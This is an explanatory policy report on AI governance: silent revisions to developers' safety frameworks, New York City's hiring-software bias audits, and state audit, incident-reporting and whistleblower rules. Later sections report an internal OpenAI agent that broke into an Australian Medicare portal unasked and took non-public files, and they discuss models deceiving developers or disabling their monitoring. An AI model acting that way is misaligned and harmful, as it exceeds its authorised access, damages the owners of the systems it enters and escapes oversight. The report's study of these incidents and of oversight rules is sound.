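A framework is of little use for holding a company accountable if the company can change it without anyone noticing. In March 2025, for example, Meta replaced its framework file without changing the version number. The change narrowed the framework's coverage from models that matched or exceeded the most capable ones available to only those that exceeded them.

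Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute set out to measure how often this kind of thing happens. In a study published in September 2026, Zhu collected 43 framework texts from the same twelve companies, together with whatever each company had published about its revisions. Seven companies had issued at least two numbered or dated versions. Zhu traced twelve of their revisions, commitment by commitment, in four steps:

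1. Find every commitment in the old version, meaning any statement in which the company binds itself to a practice, however weakly.
2. Find its counterpart in the new version and record whether the company kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated it. List any new commitments too.
3. Decide whether the change is material. It is if it alters the commitment's scope, its trigger, who acts, how strongly the company is bound, what it discloses or what follows from a result.
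4. Read only the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, and decide whether a reader would learn about the change.

A change counts as announced if the account reveals that the commitment changed and in which direction. It is partially announced if the account mentions the commitment, or the type of commitment, but not the direction or substance of the change. Otherwise it is silent. The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account fails to identify, and it has two versions:

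- strict rate = (silent + partially announced changes) ÷ all material changes
- lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its safety framework contained 42 material changes. The company announced 18, partially announced 14 and did not mention 10. The share of unannounced changes is therefore 57 per cent if partial announcements count as unannounced, and 24 per cent if they do not. OpenAI had previously promised to continue enabling external research and government access to its models. The new version had only a discretionary clause on outside evaluations, and this change was not among the twelve items in the changelog.

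Four of the twelve revisions, all xAI's, had no account of what had changed. The other eight contained 392 material changes, of which the companies announced 140, partially announced 134 and did not mention 118. The strict rate of omission, which includes partially announced changes, was 64 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 59 to 69). The lenient rate, which includes only unmentioned changes, was 30 per cent. The strict rate for a single revision ranged from 48 per cent for Google DeepMind to 86 per cent for Microsoft.

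Much therefore depends on the 134 partial announcements. Google DeepMind's framework once had a threshold for models that substantially accelerated AI progress, "e.g. 2x", compared with the rates of 2020 to 2024. In September 2025 the company replaced this with "historical rates" and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. A reader of the announcement would know which passages to check but would hardly expect a number to be gone. Microsoft's changelog was more helpful. It mentioned "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", and a reader who checked would find that the company now reviews its framework every twelve months instead of every six. A legal minimum also seems to have encouraged the company to do less in this case.

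Anthropic published an account of its February 2026 revision that ran to more than 14,000 words, in which it explained why it had loosened its promises to pause. But it announced 58 of the 86 material changes only partially or not at all. Companies that listed more separate changes had lower rates of unannounced or partially announced changes, though eight revisions are too few to establish a pattern.

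Anthropic has published a redline, a copy of the text with every change marked, for five of its other revisions. Zhu left these out of the 64 per cent because a redline shows every change by definition, but traced one of them as a check. The redline marked all five material changes in that revision, while the shorter written summaries published with it did not identify two of them.

### Weakened commitments

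Zhu also found that companies materially altered 306 existing commitments across all twelve revisions, and that 75 per cent of these changes weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. A relocated commitment remained only in a companion document or among non-binding recommendations.

That figure excludes 173 commitments that companies added, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision. With the additions included, weakenings make up just under half of all material changes. Neither figure shows whether the frameworks became weaker overall, since losing a single commitment to pause may matter more than gaining ten about documentation. Under Zhu's rules, a change that weakens a commitment in one respect also counts as a weakening if it strengthens the commitment in another. Without these mixed cases, the first figure falls to 70 per cent.

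Companies mentioned weakenings about as often as strengthenings, but more vaguely. On the strict reading, 70 per cent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33 and 30 per cent. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide the weakenings, and suggests that the people who write changelogs may simply be more interested in the new parts.

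### Can a language model do the coding?

The language model Claude Fable 5.1 helped with the first round of coding under written rules. Zhu then personally checked 244 of the 710 rows in the coding sheet, and later re-examined 249 rows where three repeat runs of the model had differed from the sheet's codes. Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty. No other person coded independently.

The models agreed closely with Zhu on whether a change was material and in which direction it went, but less on whether a company had announced it. On this last question, the two additional models scored about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Researchers usually require at least 0.667 even for tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were over whether a change was announced or only partially announced.

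This uncertainty affects the lenient rate most. The lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 per cent after the re-examination, mainly because Zhu reclassified many silent changes as partially announced, while the strict rate only fell from 67 to 64 per cent. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that companies fail to clearly announce more than half of their changes, but the share they don't mention at all is much less certain. The models also come from Anthropic, one of the companies under study. The strict rates for Anthropic's two revisions, 56 and 67 per cent, are close to the average and show no sign of favouritism, but a second human coder would be a better safeguard than another Claude model.

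### Revisions since January 2026

Zhu found no fall in the rate of silent changes after January 2026, when SB 53 began requiring a justification for material modifications. The strict rate was 60 per cent for the three revisions before the requirement began and 67 per cent for the five after.

This comparison is weaker than it looks, partly because it covers only eight revisions. One of the later five was Anthropic's voluntary policy, which is separate from its compliance framework for SB 53, and another came from Naver, a South Korean company whose models may be too small for the law to cover. Excluding both gives a rate of 66 per cent, so they don't explain the result. A better explanation is that the law requires companies to justify a modification but not to itemise it, so a company can explain in general terms why it rewrote its framework and leave out most of what it changed.

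The same data allow a rough test of whether legal liability makes companies weaken their promises. There is no sign of this yet, as the share of weakenings was 78 per cent before January 2026 and 72 per cent afterwards. However, companies knew about the law from September 2025 and may have adjusted early.

In June 2026 xAI made 44 material changes to its framework, and Zhu found no published account of them. Whether this breaches SB 53 depends partly on the meaning of "material modification", which the law does not define.

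Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens that commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text. The EU code comes closer to this than SB 53 because it requires a changelog that states how the framework changed as well as why, but an entry such as "updated safeguard requirements" might be enough to comply.

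A company's own list of changes is useful even though anyone can compare two published versions with free software. The comparison requires both versions to remain available, and Anthropic has withdrawn the first three of the four versions covered by its compliance framework's changelog, so nobody can verify the entries. Software also marks every change, including corrected commas. Zhu needed detailed rules and hundreds of individual decisions to separate the changes that mattered, whereas the people who wrote the revision already know most of them. They would still have to decide which changes are material, and could be tempted to leave some out, so the best solution is probably to publish both a list and a redline. New York's new office could try this first, because it can add publication requirements by regulation.

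### Harms that the frameworks leave out

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. New York uses the same definition.

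Most of the harms in an ordinary impact assessment fall outside it. Suppose hundreds of employers use CV-ranking programs built on the same language model, and the model ranks parents with career breaks too low. Thousands of people may lose the chance of a job, but nobody dies, no property is damaged and there is no single incident. The same is true if a model leads firms to lay off a large part of their staff. If a chatbot encouraged self-harm among vulnerable users over several years, even the resulting deaths might not count, because they would be spread over many conversations and none of the three categories clearly covers them.

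| | Safety framework under SB 53 | Fundamental rights impact assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | The developer | Certain deployers |
| Starting point | What a model is capable of | One use of a system and the people it affects |
| Harms covered | Mass casualties or huge property damage, from three kinds of event | Harm to fundamental rights, with no minimum size |
| Effect of a bad result | The safeguards or delay in the developer's own policy | The measures the deployer chooses |
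| Who can read it | Anyone, with redactions | An authority; the public gets a summary from public bodies only |

The framework has an advantage over the impact assessment because it states before the test which results would be unacceptable. The benefits agency could look at its gap of 12 to 4 and then decide that it was tolerable. Developers could set similar thresholds for social harms, but few have tried. OpenAI's first framework did track persuasion, the risk that a model could be used to change people's beliefs on a large scale. The company dropped it in April 2025 and said it would handle the risk through other policies.

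There are good reasons to keep the frameworks narrow. A developer can test whether a model helps people make weapons before anyone uses the model, but bias in hiring depends on the job, the applicants and the cut-off score, which only the deployer knows. Discrimination in hiring is already illegal, whichever software an employer uses. A framework that covers everything might also give less attention to the few risks that society could not recover from.

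The drawback is that nobody has to examine the combined effect of one model used in many products. The developer is the only party connected to all of them, and its framework does not cover discrimination. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 reports results from a bias benchmark, but the company's safety policy has no threshold for bias, so a bad score would not trigger any of the policy's safeguards.

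The EU code is broader. All signatories must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. These could include bias in a model used by hundreds of hiring tools. But the developer judges whether a risk is systemic, and the public sees at most a summary of the framework, so outsiders may not learn which risks the developer considered and rejected.

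American states have mostly dealt with social harms in separate laws. Levy (2026) reports in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that states have stepped back from broad bills, including attempts to hold developers accountable for bias, after governors vetoed or otherwise derailed them as too burdensome for the industry. Legislators have since introduced narrower bills on particular uses, such as chatbots that talk to children and systems employers use on workers and applicants.

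## New York City's published bias audits for hiring software

In 2021, New York City passed a narrow law of this kind on hiring software. Local Law 144 requires employers that screen applicants with certain tools to obtain a bias audit every year and publish a summary of it. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. Since then, two teams of researchers and the state's auditors have studied the results, so more is known about this law than about most others that require disclosures on AI.

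### Who must act

Suppose the supermarket chain has an office in New York and uses the CV-ranking program to choose staff for it. The chain must make sure an auditor has tested the program within the past year. The vendor has no such duty, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), although it may arrange an audit and share the results with customers. A city can regulate employers within its borders much more easily than software companies elsewhere, but the chain probably has no access to the model or its training data.

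The law applies only if the program "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment. Under the rules in the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021), this means one of three things:

- the employer relies on the program's output alone;
- the output counts for more than any other criterion;
- the employer uses the output to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

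An employer in New York City needs an audit if it gives the program's score a weight of 40 per cent, experience 30 and an interview 30. If it gives the score 30 and experience 40, it doesn't need one, although the same program still scores the same applicants. The employer decides for itself which weighting describes its hiring. The EU AI Act gives employers less discretion, since its high-risk category includes tools that the recruiter may override.

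The auditor must not have helped develop or use the hiring tool, and must have no financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The city doesn't approve auditors, so a company can pick its own. The audit covers the tool, not the developer of any general-purpose model inside it.

### What the public and the applicants learn

Before using the program, the chain must post a summary of the audit on the jobs section of its website. The summary gives the audit's date, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, how each group fared and the number of people whose sex or race was unknown. The chain must also post the date it started using the program, and keep all this online until six months after it last uses the program.

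The chain must notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before it uses the program on them, and must tell them which qualifications and characteristics the program will assess. A general notice on the chain's website is enough, even if it doesn't mention the specific job. Applicants can also find out what type of data the program uses, where the data come from and how long the chain keeps them. This law doesn't give them a right to see their score or learn why it was low.

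The law also refers to requests for an "alternative selection process". The city's rules require the notice to explain how to ask for an alternative if one is available, but they don't require employers to offer one. An applicant can ask for a person to read her CV instead, and the chain can refuse unless another law, such as one on disability, entitles her to it. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) therefore overstates the provision by describing it as a right to "opt out".

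### How to calculate the impact ratio

The main figure in each summary is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the group selected most often

Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, and the program puts forward 100 men and 60 women. The selection rates are 50 per cent and 30 per cent, so the impact ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.60 for women and 1.00 for men.

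The auditor does the same for racial and ethnic groups, and then for combinations such as Black women, because a gap can be larger for a combination than for either group alone. In an example in the city's rules, women have a ratio of 0.979 and Native Americans 0.85, but Native American women have 0.789. The program selected 7 of only 17 Native American women, and selecting one more would have raised their ratio to about 0.90. Auditors may leave groups that make up less than 2 per cent of the data out of the ratios. This reduces the noise from small samples, but it means the ratios may not cover some of the smallest minorities.

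The calculation changes if a program scores applicants instead of selecting them. The auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to the chain, and 50 of each score above the median. The women's ratio is 1.00. But if the chain interviews only the top 20, and 15 of those are men, women get interviews at a third of the men's rate, which the published ratio would not show.

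### A number without a pass mark

American federal agencies have long used a "four-fifths rule", under which a ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence that a selection method puts a group at a disadvantage. The rule is a guideline, not a legal limit, and Local Law 144 doesn't set this or any other threshold. The chain could publish its ratio of 0.60 and keep using the program, much as the US Forest Service could approve the ski resort once it had described the harm to the deer. But other laws still prohibit discrimination, and an applicant's lawyer could use the published ratio as evidence.

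The audit is also much narrower than a social impact assessment. It covers sex, race and ethnicity, so it would miss the problem with parents who took career breaks and any bias against older or disabled applicants. Nobody has to consult applicants, check whether the program picks good employees, or propose a remedy. The audit's advantage is that it produces a specific number that outsiders can read, whereas an organisation that follows ISO/IEC 42005 can keep its findings to itself.

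### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

The first large check of compliance took place about five months after enforcement began. For Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5 per cent) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3 per cent).

The students found no published audit for some 370 employers, but Wright and colleagues explain why this doesn't show that those employers broke the law. An employer might not use such software, or might have decided that the law doesn't cover the software it uses. It might have emailed its notices, or posted the audit somewhere the students didn't look. It might also have done an audit and decided to hide the result, which would be a violation. Because researchers don't know how many employers the law covers, they can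 count those that comply but not those that don't, a problem the team calls "null compliance". Canada's AI register poses the same difficulty.

Employers also have a reason to stay silent, because a published ratio of 0.60 could help to start a discrimination suit, which can cost far more than the fines. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts separately. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, although the law leaves unclear whether fines multiply with the number of tools or job adverts.

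Nearly all the audits in the study reported ratios above 0.8. Most hiring tools may be that even-handed, or employers with bad results may have decided that the law didn't apply to them. Readers can't tell from the study which explanation is right.

### What 116 audits contained

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The city kept no central list, so the search took hundreds of hours. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits of particular tools and jobs. Only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies had posted one. Two of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns on this issue, but the team published its data and code, so anyone can check the figures.

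| What the team found | Share |
|---|---|
| Used data from real applicants | 75 per cent of reports |
| Used test data | 16 per cent of reports |
| Type of data unclear | 9 per cent of reports |
| At least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53 per cent of audits |
| At least one impact ratio above 1 | 54 per cent of audits |
| Sex or race of some applicants missing | 83 per cent of audits |
| No date of first use found | 86 per cent of audits |
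| No job or position found | 62 per cent of audits |

The 53 per cent figure is compatible with the earlier study's better results, because one audit can contain a dozen or more ratios and a single low ratio puts the audit in this group. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none from comparisons by sex alone.

A ratio above 1 should be impossible, since the law compares every group with the one that has the highest rate. Auditors often interpreted the comparison group differently, for example by leaving out some groups when they looked for the highest rate. More than half of the audits therefore contain figures that readers can't safely compare with another employer's.

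The law allows test data when an employer has too few real applicants for a meaningful calculation, but it sets no requirements for that data. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number generator, and another audit used data that gave every group the same selection rate, so neither result is good evidence of how the tool treats people.

Audits that use real data can obscure an employer's own results, because the law lets auditors pool applicants from several employers. Suppose the chain contributes 100 men and 100 women, and the program selects 50 of the men and 30 of the women. Other employers contribute 900 men and 900 women, and the program selects half of each group. The pooled ratio for women is 0.96, and the chain can publish this instead of its own 0.60. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the data in a report came from the employer that posted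 it. Reports on tools by the vendor HireVue, posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, seemed to share some underlying results.

Pooling is well justified for small employers, whose own figures would be mostly noise. A large employer could publish its own ratio next to the pooled one, but the law doesn't require it to.

Tracking changes over time was just as hard. For 25 reports from 2023, the team found only 13 follow-up reports from 2024. Some employers or auditors had overwritten the old report by posting the new one at the same web address.

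### Applicants of unknown sex or race

Many applicants don't state their sex or race, and the city forbids auditors to infer either. The ban is understandable, because guessing someone's race from a name is unreliable and intrusive. But in several audits, applicants who hadn't given these details far outnumbered the rest.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated the highest and lowest ratio each group could have if applicants with missing demographic data were counted. Suppose a program selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, and the sex of another 50 applicants is unknown. The women's ratio, which is their selection rate divided by the men's, is 0.90. If all 50 were women and the program rejected them all, the women's selection rate would fall to 45 out of 150, or 30 per cent, and the ratio to 0.60. If it selected them all, the rate would be 95 out of 150 and the ratio about 1.27.

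Across the audits that gave the number of unknown applicants, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. The researchers acknowledge that this case is unlikely, because it assumes that the unknown applicants all belong to one group. When they assumed the same mix as among the known applicants, the figure fell to 28 per cent. Even so, a purchasing manager who sees a ratio of 0.90 can't be confident that the program passes the four-fifths test.

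Some companies claimed more for their audits than the data could support. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the published audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group. A dashboard based entirely on test data showed every result in green.

### The State Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper has summarised the findings, as have Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick's collection and could gain business from stricter enforcement.

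The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints to find violations, but complaining was difficult. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. In its guidance, the department also asks for the name and type of the tool, which an applicant who received no notice is unlikely to know.

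The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems with the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and how companies had posted the results. One company may account for several of these problems, and nobody has established that all of them were violations of the law. According to DLA Piper, the department had used neither its own enforcement workbook nor the experts in the city's technology office.

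The 32 companies came from lists compiled by Cornell researchers and the ACLU, so all of them had published something. Neither review can show how many other employers should have published an audit and didn't.

In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the department's head told the City Council in June that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. She described an "education-first approach" and said the department had not had many complaints. In its reply to the Comptroller, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This is weak reassurance, because the department had mostly waited for complaints and most test calls about the law were misrouted.

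### Enforcement since the audit

The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, more thorough reviews and, where useful, interviews and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to research why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations that did not rely on complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

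In January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, took office and put Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the FTC, in charge of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) lists Levine's first targets as hidden fees, subscriptions, delivery workers' pay and employment agencies that charged illegal fees, and doesn't include Local Law 144 among them.

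Hiring software may now get more attention. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Levine set out an AI strategy that relies on enforcing existing laws. A month later, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) noted that the department had more money, more staff and a new research division, and advised companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The New York City Council's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026), a bill introduced in May, would also create an AI office within the department to handle complaints about violations of consumer protection law.

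More staff would help with the lack of resources that Mayuga described, but it won't fix null compliance unless the department also questions employers that have published nothing. Interviewing even a small random sample of large employers about which tools they use and how much weight they give the scores would yield the estimate of non-compliance that researchers can't produce from websites.

### Employers that stopped using the tools

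Some employers responded to the law by giving up the software, according to Michael Schulman, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster. He told Columbia News Service in September 2024 that people had described this to him as one outcome of the law (*City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*). The city had not brought any enforcement actions by then, so the prospect of an audit was apparently enough to deter them. The evidence is one lawyer's account of conversations with employers, and nobody has established how many stopped or what their tools' impact ratios were.

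Whether applicants gain depends on what replaces the software. If an employer drops a program that marks down CVs containing the word "women's", as one tool reportedly did, women are likely to benefit. But some of Schulman's clients had hoped AI would help them find candidates they would otherwise have missed. In fields such as investment banking, they feared a return to recruiting through alumni associations and word of mouth. Their argument is plausible, though employers have an interest in making it. Applicants would find it hard to check because Local Law 144 doesn't require an impact ratio for human recruiters.

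An employer can also keep the program but give its score less weight, as the chain could by swapping two percentages. That may reduce the program's influence a little, but the employer no longer has to audit it or tell applicants it is used.

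## Independent checks on what developers disclose

New York's State Comptroller found potential problems in hiring audits that New York City's reviewers had missed. Published claims need independent checks, especially those from developers of the most capable models, because these developers write their own safety frameworks, run most of the tests and report the results.

If a developer reports that its new model gives novices no significant help with biological weapons, readers can't tell how hard the testers tried or whether the company left out an awkward result. California's SB 53 forbids materially false statements about such risks, but enforcing it requires someone to discover that a statement is false. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and depends on media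 reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

Lawmakers have come up with several checks:

| Check | What goes in | Who sees it | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual audit (Illinois, from 2028) | Internal records and unredacted documents | The auditor; the state and the public get a redacted report | A fine if the developer skipped the audit or broke its own framework |
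| Incident report | The date, a short description and why the incident qualifies | A state office, in confidence | A review, and perhaps a referral to other American authorities |
| Summary of risks from internal use | The developer's assessments of models it uses itself, normally every three months | A state office, in confidence | No set response |
| Whistleblower report | What an employee knows | The attorney general, a federal authority or a senior colleague | An investigation |
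| EU demand for information | Documents, and if necessary access to the model | The European Commission | A fine, or an order to restrict the model |

### Illinois's annual audit

Of the three states with a frontier AI law, only Illinois requires an outside audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). In California and New York, a large developer only has to describe how it uses outside assessors. An early version of California's bill would have required annual audits, but only from 2030, because the California State Assembly wanted to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow.

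The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the duty from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large. The audit has four steps:

1. The developer hires a firm that has experience of working with specialists in the safety of frontier models.
2. The firm gets all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may make the auditors read them on its premises and forbid them to take copies or notes.
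3. The auditors report whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess its internal controls. They also describe their methods and their own conflicts of interest.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

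The auditors test the developer mainly against its own framework. If Meta promises to hold back any model that gives "significant uplift", the auditors can check that staff ran the tests and that the right person approved the release. They can't fail the company for defining "significant" too leniently, just as an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor can't fail the vendor of the CV program for how biased the program is.

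The audit under Illinois's AI safety act covers only the section on frameworks and publication, although Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as covering the act's obligations. The audit excludes the separate duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers, but auditors can still check whether the developer follows the incident procedures in its framework.

A developer that skips the audit can face a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. A critical report has no automatic consequence, but it could give the attorney general evidence that the developer broke the framework, which is itself a violation. Illinois would accept compliance with federal rules in place of its own, but only if those rules required equivalent audits.

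### Who may audit, and who pays

The Illinois act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Such standards exist for company accounts, but nobody has yet agreed on equivalents for the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm knows how to test internal controls but may have no one who can judge a test of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, while a small research group with that expertise may never have audited a large company.

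Other states have begun to fill this gap, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. California's SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups on auditor standards, and AB 1405 creates a public register and bars anyone not on it from offering AI audits. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the companies that promised the White House to hire auditors will do the same. Illinois forbids the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But an auditor that hopes to be rehired the next year still has a reason to be lenient.

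The Transparency Coalition, which has advised lawmakers on these bills, expects auditors to protect their reputations. It cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the books of the energy company Enron. But that risk didn't stop Andersen from approving them. Andersen also earned large consulting fees from Enron, and in 2002 Congress restricted such consulting by auditors and created a public body to inspect them. The Illinois act creates no such body and leaves open whether a consulting contract counts as a financial interest.

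The state could avoid much of the conflict of interest by assigning the auditors itself and paying them from a levy on developers. Illinois already plans to charge large developers for the cost of administering the act, so it would have a way to collect the money.

### What counts as an incident

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

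- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

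Illinois copied the list almost word for word. The list is narrow. If someone stole the weights of even the most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft until someone was hurt.

A California developer has 15 days from "discovering" an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Starting in January 2027, New York will give developers 72 hours to report an incident. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, that period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. Illinois also chose a 72-hour limit, which starts when the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred.

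When a reporting deadline starts can matter as much as how many days it allows. Suppose engineers find logs on 1 March that strongly suggest a model has disabled its monitoring, and confirm it on 20 March. In New York the report would be due on 4 March. In California the developer could argue that it discovered the incident only on 20 March, and report on 4 April.

The first report can be short, but it must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a plain statement of what happened. The developer can amend it later. Members of the public may also report incidents, but California's officials are required to review only the reports from developers.

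Companies' incident reports are exempt from public records laws in California and Illinois. Confidentiality may make companies more candid, and some details could help an attacker. But a customer who is deciding whether to use a model won't learn about an incident from the state. In Illinois, the public will get anonymised, aggregated information once a year from 2029.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards, was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it found a way to run commands on the Medicare portal's server and took both public and non-public files.

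The timeline comes mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. Dates are in Australian time.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing billions of past runs |
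| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia, the agency in charge, keeps for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Staff see the email during a daily check, almost 36 hours later |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes it public |

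ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), an Associated Press story, dates the breach to 18 July, but OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) also dates it to June.

The harm seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the information "not particularly sensitive". But Marles was worried that the agent had broken in without being asked to. Albanese objected to the delay and the use of a generic inbox.

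If the American reporting laws had covered the breach, they could have shortened only part of the delay. OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia, and its security team had recorded the breach only after up to 54 of those days, at least 29 days before the company told Australia. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a full report, and admitted it should have passed on its early findings. A fixed deadline is a good remedy because a company has to report what it knows and can add the rest later. Counting from 12 August, California's deadline would have been 27 August, and New York's would have been 15 August if its law had been in force.

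California's law was already in force in June, but OpenAI probably didn't have to report the breach to the state, because it doesn't appear to meet the law's definition of an incident. Nobody died or was injured, and there was no catastrophe. The agent got past an Australian agency's defences, whereas the law's deception category covers models that deceive their own developer.

Even under a wider definition, the report would have gone to an office in California. The Illinois act lists the bodies to which officials may forward a report, all of them American. Australia would have needed its own law, or a rule requiring developers to notify the owner of any system their model has entered. Such a rule should also name a contact on the receiving side, since the news took nine days to get from the inbox to the prime minister's office.

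A reporting deadline would not have prevented the breach or revealed it earlier. A deadline could even discourage a company from looking for breaches, because the reporting period begins only when the company finds one. OpenAI found this breach because it reviewed old runs after its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face. A developer that had not done this would have had nothing to report. Auditors could reduce this problem by checking how well a company monitors its agents.

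### Whistleblowers and demands for documents

An employee may know about a problem before any auditor does. California and Illinois protect staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting, or bind them by contract to keep silent, if they have reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. In California, they can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues, and can recover legal fees if they successfully sue over a violation.

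Davis Wright Tremaine notes that New York's law has no whistleblower provisions. Illinois and California both require an anonymous internal channel, although the firm presents it as one way Illinois goes beyond California. Illinois does go further by letting employees use the attorney general's workplace hotline.

The protection has two large gaps. It doesn't cover a product engineer who happens to discover a danger, although general whistleblower laws may help. Contractors aren't covered either, because lawmakers removed them from the bill late in the legislative process, according to a California Legislature analysis. Outside testers often work as contractors, and they are among the people most likely to notice problems in a model's behavior.

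The Medicare breach would probably have fallen into another gap in SB 53. A member of OpenAI's security team who was unhappy with the delay in August could have told California's attorney general, but the act might not have protected that person, because the danger was not catastrophic and the company had probably not broken the act. SB 53 also doesn't protect disclosures to a foreign government.

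Regulators can also ask developers for documents. The European Commission has the broadest powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce requests for technical documentation and test results from developers of general-purpose models. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. A developer that refuses or supplies misleading information risks a fine.

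American state officials depend more on what developers choose to send. They can sue over a violation and obtain documents during the case, including the passages that developers redacted but must keep. But they first need some reason to suspect a violation. The Illinois act entitles officials only to the redacted audit report. It also exempts any unredacted copy they hold from freedom of information requests, so its drafters must have expected officials to get one sometimes.

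### Trust but verify

The Carnegie report of November 2026 combines these checks in a design called "trust but verify", which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* had outlined in 2025. A government that regulates AI early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits for evidence may act too late. The design therefore has public bodies check the evidence that companies disclose about their own safety practices and use it to write later rules.

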